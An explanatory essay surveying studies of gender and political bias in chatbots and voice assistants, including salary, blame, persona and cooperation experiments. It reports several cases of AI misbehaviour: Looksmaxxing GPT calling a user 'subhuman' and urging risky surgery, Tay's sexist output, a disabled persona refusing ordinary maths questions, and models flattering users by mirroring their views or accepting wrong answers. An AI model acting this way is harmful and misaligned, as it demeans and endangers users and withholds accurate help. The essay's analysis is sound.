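Later research compares models from different companies and countries. For *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, in up to six languages. Each model then judged, in a new conversation, how favourable its description was. This is closer to ordinary use than a questionnaire, because the first request doesn't mention opinions.

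Chinese models answering in Chinese were more favourable to Chinese and Soviet leaders than American models answering in English were. The American models were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians. Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini was relatively favourable to people associated with equality and environmental causes, and an early version of xAI's Grok to people associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. Google and xAI both recruit in the American AI industry, where most new hires are men, so the industry's share of men cannot by itself explain why their models differ.

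The paper's title suggests a cause, but Buyl and colleagues say they did not try to identify one. Companies in different countries train their models on different text and also employ different staff. The same model also gave different assessments when questioned in a different language, although its developers were the same. This suggests that the training text plays some role, or at least that the model's associations with each language do.

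Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, came closer to separating the causes by comparing seven models before and after post-training. They described disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and asked the models which country had acted more justifiably. They swapped the countries' roles and the order of the names so that a model would not appear biased just because it favoured the first answer.

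Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was roughly neutral about China before post-training and favoured it at odds of about 18 to 1 afterwards. Six of the seven models moved in the direction one would expect from where their makers are based. The three Western models became less favourable to China, and three of the four Chinese models became more favourable. If a coin toss had decided each model's direction, a split at least this uneven would occur one time in eight. Qwen was the only model that ended up clearly favouring China.

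The Qwen result is strong evidence that an opinion can become visible during post-training, when developers have the most direct control over the character. It does not show that anyone at Alibaba wanted the chatbot to express that opinion. Bladon and Bent point out that training for another purpose, such as helpfulness, could have changed the answers as a side effect. The earlier version might also have had a preference that the test failed to bring out.

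Some of the opinions follow the user's views rather than those of developers or authors. La Banca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence acts as an ‘ideological chameleon’ and may deepen political polarization*, reports that all 21 models in a Brazilian study changed their stance to fit the user's. A chatbot that expresses sexist opinions may therefore be repeating views from the user's earlier messages.

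### A comparison that could separate the causes

Post-training put fewer men into the stories written by the open Olmo models. This does not fit the simplest version of the argument about gender, in which male developers make chatbots see the world as men do, because post-training might then be expected to put more men into the stories. Developers may well have influenced the change, perhaps by trying to counter sexism, but in that case their intentions mattered more than their gender.

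A resemblance between a chatbot and its developers can't settle the question, because the developers also resemble the authors of the training text and share a culture with the public. To tell these influences apart, researchers could have different teams train chatbots on the same text, and have each kind of team repeat the work with different text. They could then ask every chatbot to write about an engineer of unknown gender and count how often it chose "he". Invented results might look like this:

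| | Text mostly by men | Text half by women |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly male teams | 80% "he" | 60% "he" |
| Teams with equal numbers of men and women | 76% "he" | 56% "he" |

In this example, changing the text makes a difference of 20 percentage points and changing the team makes a difference of four, so most of the bias would come from the text. If the numbers were reversed, the developers would be the better explanation. If an even larger difference appeared only when a mostly male team worked with text written mostly by men, the two causes would be reinforcing each other.

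The researchers would have to assign people to teams at random, because companies that employ more women may also have different customers, policies or budgets, any of which could affect the chatbot. They would need several teams of each kind, since a single team might be unusual for reasons unrelated to gender. They would also have to give every team the same brief, because the examples of KAI and Cortana suggest that what an employer asks for can matter more than who does the writing.

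Training many models from the beginning would be very expensive, but part of the question could be tested for much less. Researchers could take one model that has finished pre-training, show the same pairs of answers to a group of women and a group of men, and train one copy on each group's preferences. Any consistent difference between the copies, beyond the variation from repeating the training on one group's choices, would come from the people judging the answers. A similar experiment has already tested the effect of the underlying model. One developer trained reward models on identical preferences, and those built on Llama and on Gemma still rewarded different things. The comparison between groups of judges is still missing.

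## Which stereotypes are built into chatbots that are given a gender?

A company that gives a chatbot a woman's name or voice usually also chooses a job and a personality to go with it. The best-known examples are Apple's Siri, Amazon's Alexa, Microsoft's Cortana and Google Assistant, which appeared between 2011 and 2016, all with a female-sounding default voice. Brookings' *How AI bots and voice assistants reinforce gender bias* estimates that these four had about 92% of the American market for smartphone assistants.

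### "I'd blush if I could"

In 2017, Leah Fessler of the news site Quartz tried insults and sexual remarks on the four assistants. Brookings repeated the exercise in July 2020. These are some of the replies to "You're a bitch":

| Assistant | 2017 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Siri | "I'd blush if I could" | "I won't respond to that" |
| Cortana | "Well, that's not going to get us anywhere" | "Moving on" |
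| Alexa | "Well, thanks for the feedback" | A dismissive noise |
| Google Assistant | "My apologies, I don't understand" | "Please don't talk to me that way" |

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, used Siri's 2017 reply as the title of a 2019 report. The report concluded that the prominence of female-sounding assistants encourages stereotypes of women as submissive and compliant. This is a claim about both how the assistants depict women and how they affect people. The replies are good evidence for the first part, because a female-sounding character who thanks a user for an insult is a demeaning picture of a woman, whether or not it influences anyone.

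Companies programmed many of the replies, so responsibility for them is easier to assign than responsibility for an association that a language model learned from billions of sentences. The companies could also rewrite those replies.

Critics disagree about how much the rewriting achieved. Brookings considers the 2020 replies clearly more negative than the earlier ones. Gendered Innovations, a Stanford University project, objects that later replies such as Siri's "I don't know how to respond to that" still deflect the insult without calling it unacceptable. Of the 2020 replies in the table, only Google Assistant's asks the user to stop. But it answered "Can I have sex with you?" with a web search, and "You're a naughty girl" with details of a Beyoncé song.

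Several test phrases, including "You're a naughty girl", were insults or remarks aimed at women. Neither exercise compared the replies with those of a male-voiced assistant, so neither can show whether the companies would have written less submissive replies for one.

The companies were slower to change the voices. When Brookings asked the four assistants about their gender in 2020, none claimed to have one. One of Siri's answers was "Animals and French nouns have genders. I do not." But Siri offered both male and female voices in 34 languages or regional varieties, and defaulted to the female one in about 27 of them, including American English. Alexa's only general-purpose voice was female, although users could buy celebrity voices for some functions. Cortana had just gained a male voice but kept the female default. Google had gone furthest, assigning a starting voice at random and naming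 the voices after colours.

In 2021, Apple stopped preselecting a female voice for English-speaking users and began asking them to choose a voice when they set up a device. Microsoft has since discontinued Cortana.

### Do users prefer a female voice?

The usual justification is that people prefer female voices, especially when they need help. Gendered Innovations traces this argument to research from 2013, and the Cortana team gave a similar reason, that people perceive women as more helpful.

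Siri's history counts against the strong version of this argument. Apple launched it with a male voice in Britain and a female one in the United States, and in 2020 Siri still defaulted to a male voice in about seven of the 34 languages and varieties that offered both. Apple evidently did not think that a helpful assistant had to sound female everywhere. This doesn't prove that British users preferred a male voice, because Apple chose the default for them. Comparing how many people in each country switched to the other voice would give better evidence of their preferences.

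The share of people who use a female voice is a poor measure of preference, because many people never change the default. Suppose that 10% of users who start with a female voice switch to a male one, and 15% of those who start with a male voice switch to a female one, which amounts to a slight preference for female voices. If everyone starts with a female voice, 90% will end up using one, which looks like overwhelming demand, but the figure will be only 15% if everyone starts with a male voice. If starting voices are assigned at random, as at Google, it will be 52.5%. Random assignment lets a company measure preference and habit separately.

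Even if people do prefer female assistants, that preference could come from the stereotype. In research from the 1990s that Brookings describes, Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass found that people applied gender stereotypes to male- and female-sounding computer voices. More recently, participants in Wong and Kim's research perceived ChatGPT as more female than male when it gave emotional support. If people like female helpers because they expect women to help, a company that satisfies this preference will also confirm the expectation.

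According to Gendered Innovations, Rachel Adams and Nóra Ni Loideain argue that feminised assistants indirectly discriminate against women in ways that violate the UN convention on discrimination against women. They suggest that regulators could use existing instruments, including the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and the consumer-protection powers of the US Federal Trade Commission. The injury is difficult to identify. An assistant loses nothing when a user orders it about, so the argument depends on harm to women, either from the demeaning depiction itself or from its influence on how people behave.

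Avoiding a gender is harder for a chatbot that speaks than for one that only writes. The text chatbot KAI could avoid naming a gender, but listeners can often infer one from the pitch of a voice. Developers in Denmark made a voice called Q by combining recordings of gender-fluid people, at a pitch between 145 and 175 hertz, a range that listeners find difficult to classify as male or female.

### Flirtation as a feature

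The next dispute about a female voice was more about its manner than its obedience. In May 2024, OpenAI demonstrated a version of ChatGPT that could talk, sing and joke with the company's staff. The voice, called Sky, was bubbly and sometimes breathy, and it giggled. Some listeners admired how human it sounded, while others complained that it seemed to be flirting with them.

The actress Scarlett Johansson objected that Sky resembled her voice in *Her*, a 2013 film about a man who falls in love with his virtual assistant. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, denied copying her, but on the day of the demonstration he had posted the single word "her". OpenAI withdrew the voice about a week later.

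Johansson's objection was about her rights over her own voice, and it would have been the same if the character had been stern and distant. The complaint about gender stereotypes is that a company gave a general-purpose assistant, which people might use for homework or tax questions, the manner of a flirtatious woman, and it applies regardless of who recorded Sky. Altman's post made that manner harder to dismiss as an accident of intonation, since the assistant in the film is a love interest.

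Flirtation can be the purpose of a companion character. xAI's chatbot Grok offers users a choice of companions, including Ani, a flirtatious young woman in the style of Japanese animation, and Bad Rudi, a foul-mouthed red panda. Both are meant to be outrageous, the woman by being sexually available and the panda by being rude. Brookings mentions an even starker pair of physical robots: Harmony, a sex robot with the body of a white woman, and Albert Einstein HUBO, modelled on the physicist.

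Four characters are too few to establish a pattern across the industry, and Brookings chose two of them as illustrations. A fair count would need to include every character a company offers, with its gender and advertised traits. It would also have to treat companions differently from default assistants, because someone who selects Ani has asked for flirtation, whereas people who watched the Sky demonstration had been promised an assistant. Consent affects the user's experience but not how the character depicts women.

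### Sexist opinions without a woman's voice

A persona can also be sexist in what it tells people. "Looksmaxxing GPT", a version of ChatGPT that a user had customised with added instructions and data, rated men's faces in photographs and advised the men on how to become more attractive. White found in *OpenAI featured chatbot is pushing extreme surgeries to “subhuman” men* that OpenAI then listed it sixth in the "Lifestyle" section of its public collection of customised chatbots.

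The chatbot used the vocabulary of incel forums, where men who call themselves involuntarily celibate discuss their failures with women and often blame women for them. It told users that women were "hypergamous by nature", meaning that they always seek higher-status men, and that technology had given them sexual power over average men. It classified one man as "subhuman" and recommended at least eight procedures, including jaw implants and an operation to break and reposition his jaw. It estimated that the facial surgery would cost $50,000 to $200,000.

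The same answers demeaned women and harmed the men who asked for advice. A user who already felt rejected received apparent sympathy, an explanation that blamed women and a list of dangerous operations. A test that only counted hostile statements about women would miss much of this harm.

Looksmaxxing GPT was trained on the same text as ordinary ChatGPT, but its creator's additions brought out a character that OpenAI's default persona normally does not present. Post-training had not removed the model's ability to write as that character. White's examples don't include the creator's instructions, so they can't show how much of the ideology came from those instructions and how much from forum posts in the training data. OpenAI could easily compare the model's responses to the same photographs and questions with and without the additions.

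OpenAI's decision to feature the chatbot is easier to judge. The company says it reviews customised chatbots for compliance with its rules and puts featured ones through an additional system of automated and human review. White reports that OpenAI at first refused to act on complaints, then removed the chatbot on 5 June.

Giving a chatbot a female persona does not necessarily make it less sexist. Microsoft designed Tay, a chatbot it released in 2016, as a fun-loving young woman who would learn from small talk with the public. In less than 24 hours it was producing sexist and racist messages. Gendered Innovations attributes this to the lack of any adequate defence against the bias in what people fed it.

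### What "You are a woman" does to a model

When a system prompt assigns a gender, the model bases its answer on the assigned gender as well as the question. If it has learned that women in text tend to write or behave in a certain way, it will be more likely to answer that way when assigned a female persona. This may be what the user wants in a short story, but the right answers on a physics test are the same for everyone, so any change in accuracy comes from what the model associates with the character.

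Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Bias Runs Deep*, using models that are now obsolete. They told each model to adopt an identity, such as "a man", "a religious person" or "a physically-disabled person", and answer accordingly. They then gave it 24 sets of questions on subjects including mathematics, law, medicine and programming, and compared its scores with those it got as "a human".

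The largest effects had little to do with gender. In the main experiment, which used the June 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5, the physically disabled persona scored on average a third lower than the able-bodied one. The model often refused to answer, for example on the grounds that a disabled person could not do the calculation. When asked directly whether disability affected mathematical ability, the same model answered that it did not.

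The results for gender varied from model to model:

| Model | Effect of gender personas |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5, June 2023 | "A man" and "a woman" scored about as well as "a human"; "a woman" had the highest score of all 19 personas |
| ChatGPT-3.5, November 2023 | Two gender personas differed significantly on 23 of the 24 sets |
| Llama 2 70B | Two gender personas differed significantly on 13 sets, with large gaps between "a man" and "a non-binary person" |
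| GPT-4 Turbo | No gender persona scored significantly differently from "a human" overall |

The experiment does not support the simple prediction that a model told to be a woman will become worse at mathematics. It also shows that customers can't assume a result for one version of a model will hold for the next, even when the versions appear only five months apart, as the two versions of ChatGPT-3.5 did.

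The method may explain some of that contrast. Gupta and colleagues averaged the June results over three wordings of the instruction and three runs of each, but tested the other models with one wording and one run. The wording made a large difference in June, when the average loss for the physically disabled persona rose from 40% to 53% with one of the three instructions. The table's counts are also for whichever pair of gender personas differed most often, so they are larger than the count for a typical pair.

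The instructions were also unusually demanding. One told the model that its answers should "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona", which comes close to asking it to guess what such a person would not know. A company that names its assistant Emma does not ask for this. The experiment is therefore better evidence about role-play and simulated survey respondents than about the accuracy of an assistant presented as female.

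Later research on assigned identities has examined other kinds of error. In *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*, Dash, Reymond and colleagues gave models eight personas to test whether they would favour conclusions that suited those identities. This differs from an arithmetic error because the model may reason well until the evidence doesn't suit its persona.

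The chats that Fadaei and colleagues ran show that current models still encode the gender stereotypes and will act them out on request. But the experiment measured how the chatbots came across, not how accurately they answered, so it can't confirm or overturn the 2023 results.

### Cooperation with a labelled partner

A gendered persona can also change how people behave toward the system. In *AI’s assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025) studied this by having 402 people in the United Kingdom play the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. They do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but a player who defects against a cooperative partner does best of all, and the partner does badly.

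Participants saw a label and an icon showing whether each partner was a human or an AI, and whether it was female, male, non-binary or without a gender identity. They chose whether to cooperate or defect and predicted their partner's choice. The predictions help explain why participants defected. Those who defect while expecting cooperation are exploiting their partner, while those who expect the partner to defect may only be protecting themselves.

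The last two columns below combine human and AI partners. They are calculated from the published shares of each motive and give the percentage of all decisions:

| Partner's label | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI | Exploited the partner | Defected out of distrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 62.2% | 55.0% | 20% | 21% |
| Male | 39.1% | 40.3% | 11% | 49% |
| Non-binary | 52.5% | 47.5% | 22% | 28% |
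| No gender identity | 49.0% | 48.5% | 19% | 32% |

Cooperation was almost 15 percentage points higher when an AI partner was labelled "female" than when it was labelled "male". Participants didn't talk with the partner or hear a voice, so nothing else about it explained the difference. The gap was 23 points with human partners, so the bias carried over to AI but was somewhat smaller.

Counted over all decisions, participants exploited female-labelled partners about as often as non-binary ones. When participants defected against a female-labelled partner, they expected her to cooperate 48.6% of the time, the highest figure for any label, but they defected against these partners less often. They exploited male-labelled partners much less and distrusted them far more. Bazazi and colleagues also found that participants treated the other three groups much alike.

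The paper's summary states that participants exploited female-labelled AI and distrusted male-labelled AI more than humans with the same labels. Its detailed results support only the claim about exploitation. Participants distrusted male humans most often. *Humans bring gender bias to interactions with AI* (2025), an announcement from LMU, the Munich university where one of the researchers works, describes the distrust of male-labelled AI and male humans as comparable.

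The evidence is modest even for the first half. Participants cooperated with female-labelled AI 7 points less than with women, a difference that would arise by chance about 4% of the time if there were no real effect. This was one of four such comparisons, one for each label, and a test of all four together found no significant difference. Across all labels, exploitation accounted for 41% of defections against AI partners and 30% of those against humans. The treatment of female-labelled AI may therefore combine a general willingness to exploit machines with an existing bias toward women, without any special hostility to female machines.

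Cooperation also varied with the participants' own gender. Women cooperated with AI and human partners at almost the same rate (51.9% and 52.9%). Men cooperated less with AI partners (42.7%) than with human partners (47.9%), mainly because they exploited the AI partners more. Both men and women cooperated more with female-labelled AI than with male-labelled AI.

### Pay and authority

A female label increased cooperation in the game, but a female appearance reduced the amount of money people gave an AI assistant in a simulated office. Researchers at the University of Limerick had 189 people work in virtual reality with AI assistants that used the same technology but took different forms: a text chatbot, a faceless robot on the desk, or a human-like figure sitting beside the participant. The human-like assistant was either a man called Johan or a woman called Johanna. Participants then divided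 real money between themselves and the assistant.

Landymore (2026), in *There's Even a Pay Gap Between Male and Female AI Agents*, reports that Johanna received 10.25% less than Johan for the same work. Bhutia, in *AI Gender Bias*, reports that Johan received 10.25% more than Johanna, which is a slightly smaller gap. If Johan gets €100, Johanna gets €89.75 by Landymore's account and €90.70 by Bhutia's. Both gaps are close to the 10% in the headline of Euronews' *Female AI agents would get paid 10% less than male ones* (2026).

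In interviews, participants denied that the assistant's gender mattered to them, and many said that they preferred an AI that was clearly not human. But they gave more money and more credit to the human-like assistants. This is another reason to be careful with the claim that users prefer a certain voice or face, since people may say they prefer one assistant, cooperate more with another and reward a third.

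Participants may have paid Johanna less than Johan because they valued a woman's work less. But they also perceived her as less human-like, and they paid more to assistants that seemed human. If her face or movements were less convincing, that could explain part of the pay gap. Earlier research that Bazazi and colleagues cite found instead that people see female bots as more human than male ones, so the result may depend on the particular figures. An experiment with several male and female figures, matched for realism, would help separate the effect of gender from that of animation quality.

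People can also react differently to a gendered AI when it has authority over them. Cui and Yasseri (2026) had teams of three solve a short puzzle, after which a human or AI manager chose one member for a small bonus. Participants who missed out reacted more negatively when the manager was a female AI, although the decision was the same. Brookings describes a similar pattern in human workplaces, where people expect women to be accommodating and penalise them for being assertive.

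So the higher cooperation rate doesn't mean that a female persona will always be more welcome. The cooperating partner had asked for nothing, while the manager had refused somebody a reward. A female label may help an assistant that mostly carries out requests but hurt it when it has to refuse one.

### How much abuse, and does it spread?

Brookings cites an estimate by Robin Labs, which makes digital assistants, that at least 5% of requests to such assistants are sexually explicit. People also cite a much higher figure, that up to half of exchanges with chatbots are abusive. The two figures could differ because they measure different things. An insult can be abusive without being sexual, and an "exchange" can mean one message or a whole conversation.

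The unit matters more than one might expect. If each message had an independent 5% chance of being explicit, a conversation of 14 messages would contain at least one such message with a probability of

1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51

The same behaviour would then produce a rate of 5% by one count and about half by the other. But abusive messages probably cluster among certain users, which would lower the share of affected conversations. This calculation does not show where the figure of one half came from. Without the original data and a definition of abuse, that figure should not be used as an estimate for current chatbots.

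Neither figure shows that people abuse female-coded assistants more than male-coded ones. Gendered Innovations reports that users often harass assistants with female names and voices, but for years most people had assistants of this kind. A paired test would randomly assign users a male or female voice for the same assistant and compare the rates of abuse.

Many critics worry most about how using these chatbots affects the way people treat each other. Safiya Noble, a professor at UCLA, has argued that voice assistants teach people, and children in particular, that women exist to respond on demand. Gendered Innovations warns that people who harass AI may also harass women. Bazazi and colleagues suggest that exploiting a female-labelled AI could become a habit that people carry into their dealings with each other.

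These experiments show that people apply existing gender biases to machines. This does not imply that treating a machine badly makes anyone treat women worse, which the experiments did not test. The two behaviors could be related even if the machine has no influence, because a man who despises women might insult both his female colleagues and the assistant on his phone. Insulting a machine might even take the place of insulting a person, though these experiments provide no evidence for that either.

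Researchers could test for carry-over with a modified version of the cooperation game. They would randomly assign participants to play many rounds against AI partners that always cooperate, labelled female for one group and given no gender for the other. Everyone would then play against real men and women. If the first group exploited women more often than the second group did, but exploited men about as often, the female-labelled AI would be the likely cause. A similar experiment over several months, with voice assistants in people's homes, could show whether the effect lasts outside a game.

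## Do chatbots answer women and men differently?

A chatbot may answer the same question differently depending on the gender of the person asking. Researchers test for this by sending pairs of requests that differ only in a gender cue.

### One salary question, two users

Suppose a woman and a man with the same career apply for the same senior job in medicine, and each asks a chatbot what salary to request. If their messages differ only in "I am a female" and "I am a male", any consistent difference between the answers comes from those words.

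A chatbot's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a difference between women's and men's answers has to be consistent to count as good evidence. In an invented example, the man's answers average $160,000 and the woman's $152,000, with a standard deviation of $8,000 for each. If both ask once, the woman will get the higher figure about one time in four. If both ask 30 times, the man's average will almost certainly be higher. One pair of screenshots is therefore weak evidence, whichever person gets the higher figure.

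In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025), Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues ran this test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o Mini, Qwen 2.5 Plus and Mixtral 8x22B. The imaginary user was applying for a junior or senior post in one of five fields in Denver, Colorado, and asked for a single dollar figure. The researchers sent each request 30 times. They chose Denver to avoid the distorting effect of technology salaries in the San Francisco Bay Area, the location used in an earlier audit of OpenAI's models, *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (2024).

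The models often advised women to ask for substantially less than men. The paper charts the dollar amounts and reports significant differences in 111 of 400 comparisons, or 27.8%. Because the researchers also varied the user's ethnicity and migrant status, only 40 of the 400 comparisons were between a woman and a man, so the 27.8% doesn't measure how often gender gaps occurred. The most extreme test doesn't isolate gender either. The models gave a "male Asian expatriate" significantly higher figures than a "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 cases, but the two users also differed in ethnicity and migrant status.

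A chatbot might suggest that women request lower salaries because women earn less in its training data. But a user who asks what salary to request is asking for negotiating advice rather than a prediction of her pay. A low opening request can lower the final offer, so advice that reproduces the pay gap would help preserve it.

Another of the paper's experiments found the opposite bias. The user answered a multiple-choice question and asked whether the answer was correct. Wherever the results for women and men differed significantly, the model had accepted the woman's answers more often, including wrong ones. Sorokovikova and colleagues suspect that training has made models more agreeable toward groups that are often stereotyped. A woman using such a model to revise for an exam would learn less because it would correct fewer of her mistakes.

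All four models date from 2024, so the gaps may differ in size for current models. The messages also stated the user's gender outright, which people seldom do. Sorokovikova and colleagues point out that a chatbot with memory may already have stored the user's gender from earlier conversations, though they did not test this.

### Advice to girls and boys

Plan International, a children's rights organisation, released a report on ChatGPT in October 2026. According to Demokraatti's *Selvitys* (2026), ChatGPT suggested careers such as nursing or childcare to users who identified as girls, and medicine or firefighting to boys. It also encouraged boys to ask for higher pay. Bustos (2026), in *Detectan sexismo en ChatGPT con consejos laborales y salariales distintos*, also reports that job and salary advice depended on the user's gender. The pay result agrees with the experiment on the 2024 models,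 but the report did not repeat that experiment with the same prompts.

Some of the stereotyped advice put boys at a disadvantage. Demokraatti reports that ChatGPT sometimes warned girls about eating disorders but never boys, which the researchers said could reinforce the mistaken idea that these illnesses mainly concern girls. Sisó's *Un nuevo informe revela sesgos de género en la IA* (2026) adds that the report found gaps in the protection of teenagers generally. In what appears to be the same study, a teenage girl told ChatGPT she felt "sad and useless". Europa Press' *La IA aconseja música a las chicas y deporte a los chicos* (2026) reports that the chatbot recommended music to girls and sport to boys who asked the same question.

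Some of these differences are more serious than others. Music and sport are both sensible suggestions for a sad teenager, but doctors earn more than nurses and have more authority. The examples show that ChatGPT can answer in these ways, but not how often it does. A later version may answer differently.

A larger audit, LLYC's *AI amplifies gender bias for young women*, is less authoritative than academic work because it comes from a communications consultancy. Researchers analysed 9,600 recommendations to people aged 16 to 25 in 12 countries during 2025, and examined five models, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. The models treated young women as fragile in 56% of cases, but this figure must be compared with the one for young men to show a gender gap. Luisa García, who coordinated the work, argues that AI cannot be expected to change its responses if reality does not change. The Olmo models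 suggest otherwise, since post-training greatly increased the number of women in their stories while the labour market stayed the same.

### When nobody states a gender

A chatbot can also infer gender from the way someone writes, as earlier research on essays showed. Weak clues add up over a long conversation. Suppose that women use each of five expressions 1.5 times as often as men. For a user who is equally likely to be a woman or a man, seeing all five changes the odds from 1 to 1 to

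1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6 to 1

which is an 88% chance that the user is a woman. Real clues overlap, because someone who writes "maybe" is also more likely to write "I think", so the true figure would be lower.

In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) studied whether gendered phrasing affects the help people get with professional writing. They took 427 real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 rewrite each one in two styles. The first used features that linguists associate with women: hedges such as "maybe", tag questions such as "isn't it?", words such as "we" and "our", and adjectives such as "lovely". The second avoided these features. For example, one request became "Let's compose an email together to arrange our mid-year appraisal with our team" in the first style and "Compose an email to schedule a Mid-year review with your team" in the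 second.

The researchers sent both versions to GPT-4, Gemma 2 27B, Mistral 7B and a small Llama model. For emails and job applications, the style associated with women generally produced replies that were easier to read, with shorter words and a lower school-grade level. GPT-4's replies to that style were also less formal for emails, job applications and resignation letters. The differences were weakest for resignation letters, of which there were only 27.

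Replies that are easier to read aren't necessarily worse, and many workplace emails would benefit from shorter words. The evidence that replies to the women's style were less effective is preliminary. Van Koevering told Human Resources Director (*AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work*, 2026) that an AI judge usually rated the replies to the men's style as more authoritative and competent, but colleagues or employers might judge them differently.

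The cause could be harmless. Answering a casual message casually is reasonable, and the chatbot would do the same for a man who wrote that way. Matching the user's tone becomes a problem when the reply is a document for somebody else, because a job application should suit the employer, not the tone of the request.

Van Koevering and Field argue that such mirroring cannot explain their results. The complexity of a request predicted at most 34% of the variation in the complexity of GPT-4's replies, and usually much less. For the formality of emails, the figure was 3.7%.

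These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because replies vary for many reasons, most of which have nothing to do with the two styles. If two equally large groups differ by *d* standard deviations, the difference between them accounts for only

d² / (d² + 4)

of the total variation. A gap of 0.4 standard deviations would account for less than 4%. Mirroring could therefore explain only 4% of the variation and still be responsible for the entire gap between the styles.

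In a more persuasive check, the researchers tested whether the replies scored lower simply because hedges and the other features had carried over into them. Such carryover explained part of the difference for a few measures, but never all of it. GPT-4 also didn't copy everything. The requests in the women's style contained at least seven times as much polite language, yet the replies to both styles were equally polite.

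It is less clear that GPT-4 was reacting to gender. When the researchers added "Sign off as" and a common male or female name to the requests, the name had almost no effect on the replies. If GPT-4 had simplified its writing because a request seemed to come from a woman, a woman's name should have had some effect too.

The researchers also used a simple classifier to read the small Llama model's internal numbers. It identified the style of the request with 98.8% accuracy but the gender of the name with only 71.7%, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy for both peaked at the same stage of processing, which fits the paper's suggestion that style works as a stand-in for gender. However, the model seems to represent the two largely separately. The simplest explanation is that the model reacts to the style itself, which would still put women at a disadvantage if they use that style more often.

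The size of the disadvantage depends on how people actually write. In a large collection of real requests, hedges appeared in about 5% of full sentences and tag questions in less than 1%, while the rewritten requests combined several of these features. Readers also found the rewritten requests somewhat less realistic than real ones. An average woman and an average man would probably see a much smaller difference than these two styles produced. The study dates from August 2026, but its models are older and three of them are small, so it doesn't show how the leading chatbots of 2026 respond.

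### Who gets the blame

When users describe something they have done wrong, men tend to get the harsher reply. Si, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Harsher on Male?* with GAMA-Bench, a collection of 1,298 conflicts. Language models wrote each conflict without genders, and other models and human experts removed cases that hinted at them. The researchers then produced two first-person versions of each conflict. In one conflict, a user who keeps bees with a partner has used the money for the bees' winter sugar for something else, and asks whether this was reasonable. One version begins "I am a man" and mentions a girlfriend, and the other begins "I am a woman" and mentions a boyfriend.

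In another set of conflicts, which took place in public or at work, only the user's gender changed, and the other person's gender was unstated. The table shows how often the replies placed all the blame on the user, and the gap between male and female users in percentage points.

| Model | Couples: male user | Couples: female user | Gap, couples | Gap, public conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88.2% | 62.6% | 25.6 | 9.4 |
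| GPT-5.4 | 90.2% | 67.9% | 22.3 | 2.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.9% | 66.9% | 21.0 | 11.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.9% | 66.6% | 22.3 | 10.5 |
| Qwen3 | 71.1% | 38.7% | 32.5 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.2% | 70.2% | 18.0 | 4.9 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 76.7% | 39.3% | 37.4 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 85.2% | 61.0% | 24.3 | 5.3 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 55.7% | 36.7% | 19.0 | 5.1 |
| Kimi 2.5 | 95.7% | 88.2% | 7.5 | 1.8 |

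All ten models blamed men more often than women, by 23 points on average in conflicts between couples and 6 points in public conflicts. In the couples' conflicts, men also got about three more punitive words per reply, while women got more sympathy and more explanations of their behaviour. The gaps generally shrank as the misconduct became more serious. In public conflicts, most models rated the same act about equally serious for both genders, so the bias was more in how they addressed the user than in how they rated the act.

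Gemini 3 Pro scored the replies, although it was also one of the models tested. When GPT-5.4 scored them instead, the gaps were in the same direction in 97.5% of comparisons. Three people compared 200 pairs of replies without knowing the user's gender, and the scores matched their majority view in 76–83% of cases, depending on the measure. Gemini's own bias is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

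The newest OpenAI model in the test, GPT-5.4, dates from March 2026. The gap has persisted through at least one change of model version at OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. It fell sharply for couples between Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, but rose slightly between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Among the smaller Qwen3 models tested, the gap grew with model size, and letting a model reason at length before answering did not reliably reduce it.

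As Popular AI (2026) explains in *AI judges men more harshly. Can you trust its relationship advice?*, the experiment with couples has a flaw. Changing the user from a man to a woman also changes the partner from a woman to a man, so a harsher reply to the man could mean that the model is severe with men or protective of women.

Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, separated these two explanations using 11,270 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were at fault. GPT-4o rewrote each post in four versions, one for each combination of the poster's and the other person's gender. Four models then judged whether the poster was to blame. In the table, numbers below 1 mean the change lowered the odds of blame, and numbers above 1 mean it raised them.

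| Model | Poster becomes a woman | Other person becomes a woman | Verdicts that changed with gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | × 0.65 | × 9.2 | 10.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | × 0.48 | × 8.1 | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Qwen 32B | × 0.74 | × 3.5 | 6.3% |
| Qwen 32B | × 0.91 | × 2.7 | 19.1% |

Both explanations are correct, but protectiveness toward women was the stronger effect. Suppose GPT-5 mini has a 10% chance of blaming a male poster for his part in a dispute with another man. If the poster is a woman, the chance falls to about 7%. If the poster is still a man but the other person is a woman, it rises to about 51%. GAMA-Bench swapped both genders in its couples, going from a woman in a dispute with a man to a man in a dispute with a woman. That swap would multiply the odds of blame by about 14, mostly because of the other person's gender.

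These large multipliers can make the effect seem bigger than it is, because most disputes had a clear answer that gender did not change. Across all comparisons, verdicts changed in women's favour only 1.7 to 5.2 percentage points more often than in the opposite direction.

In one post, the writer had refused to move near a partner's university because the degree did not seem worth the extra rent and debt. When the writer was a man, all four models found him blameless if the partner was his boyfriend, but three blamed him if the partner was his girlfriend. Qwen called the refusal "inconsiderate".

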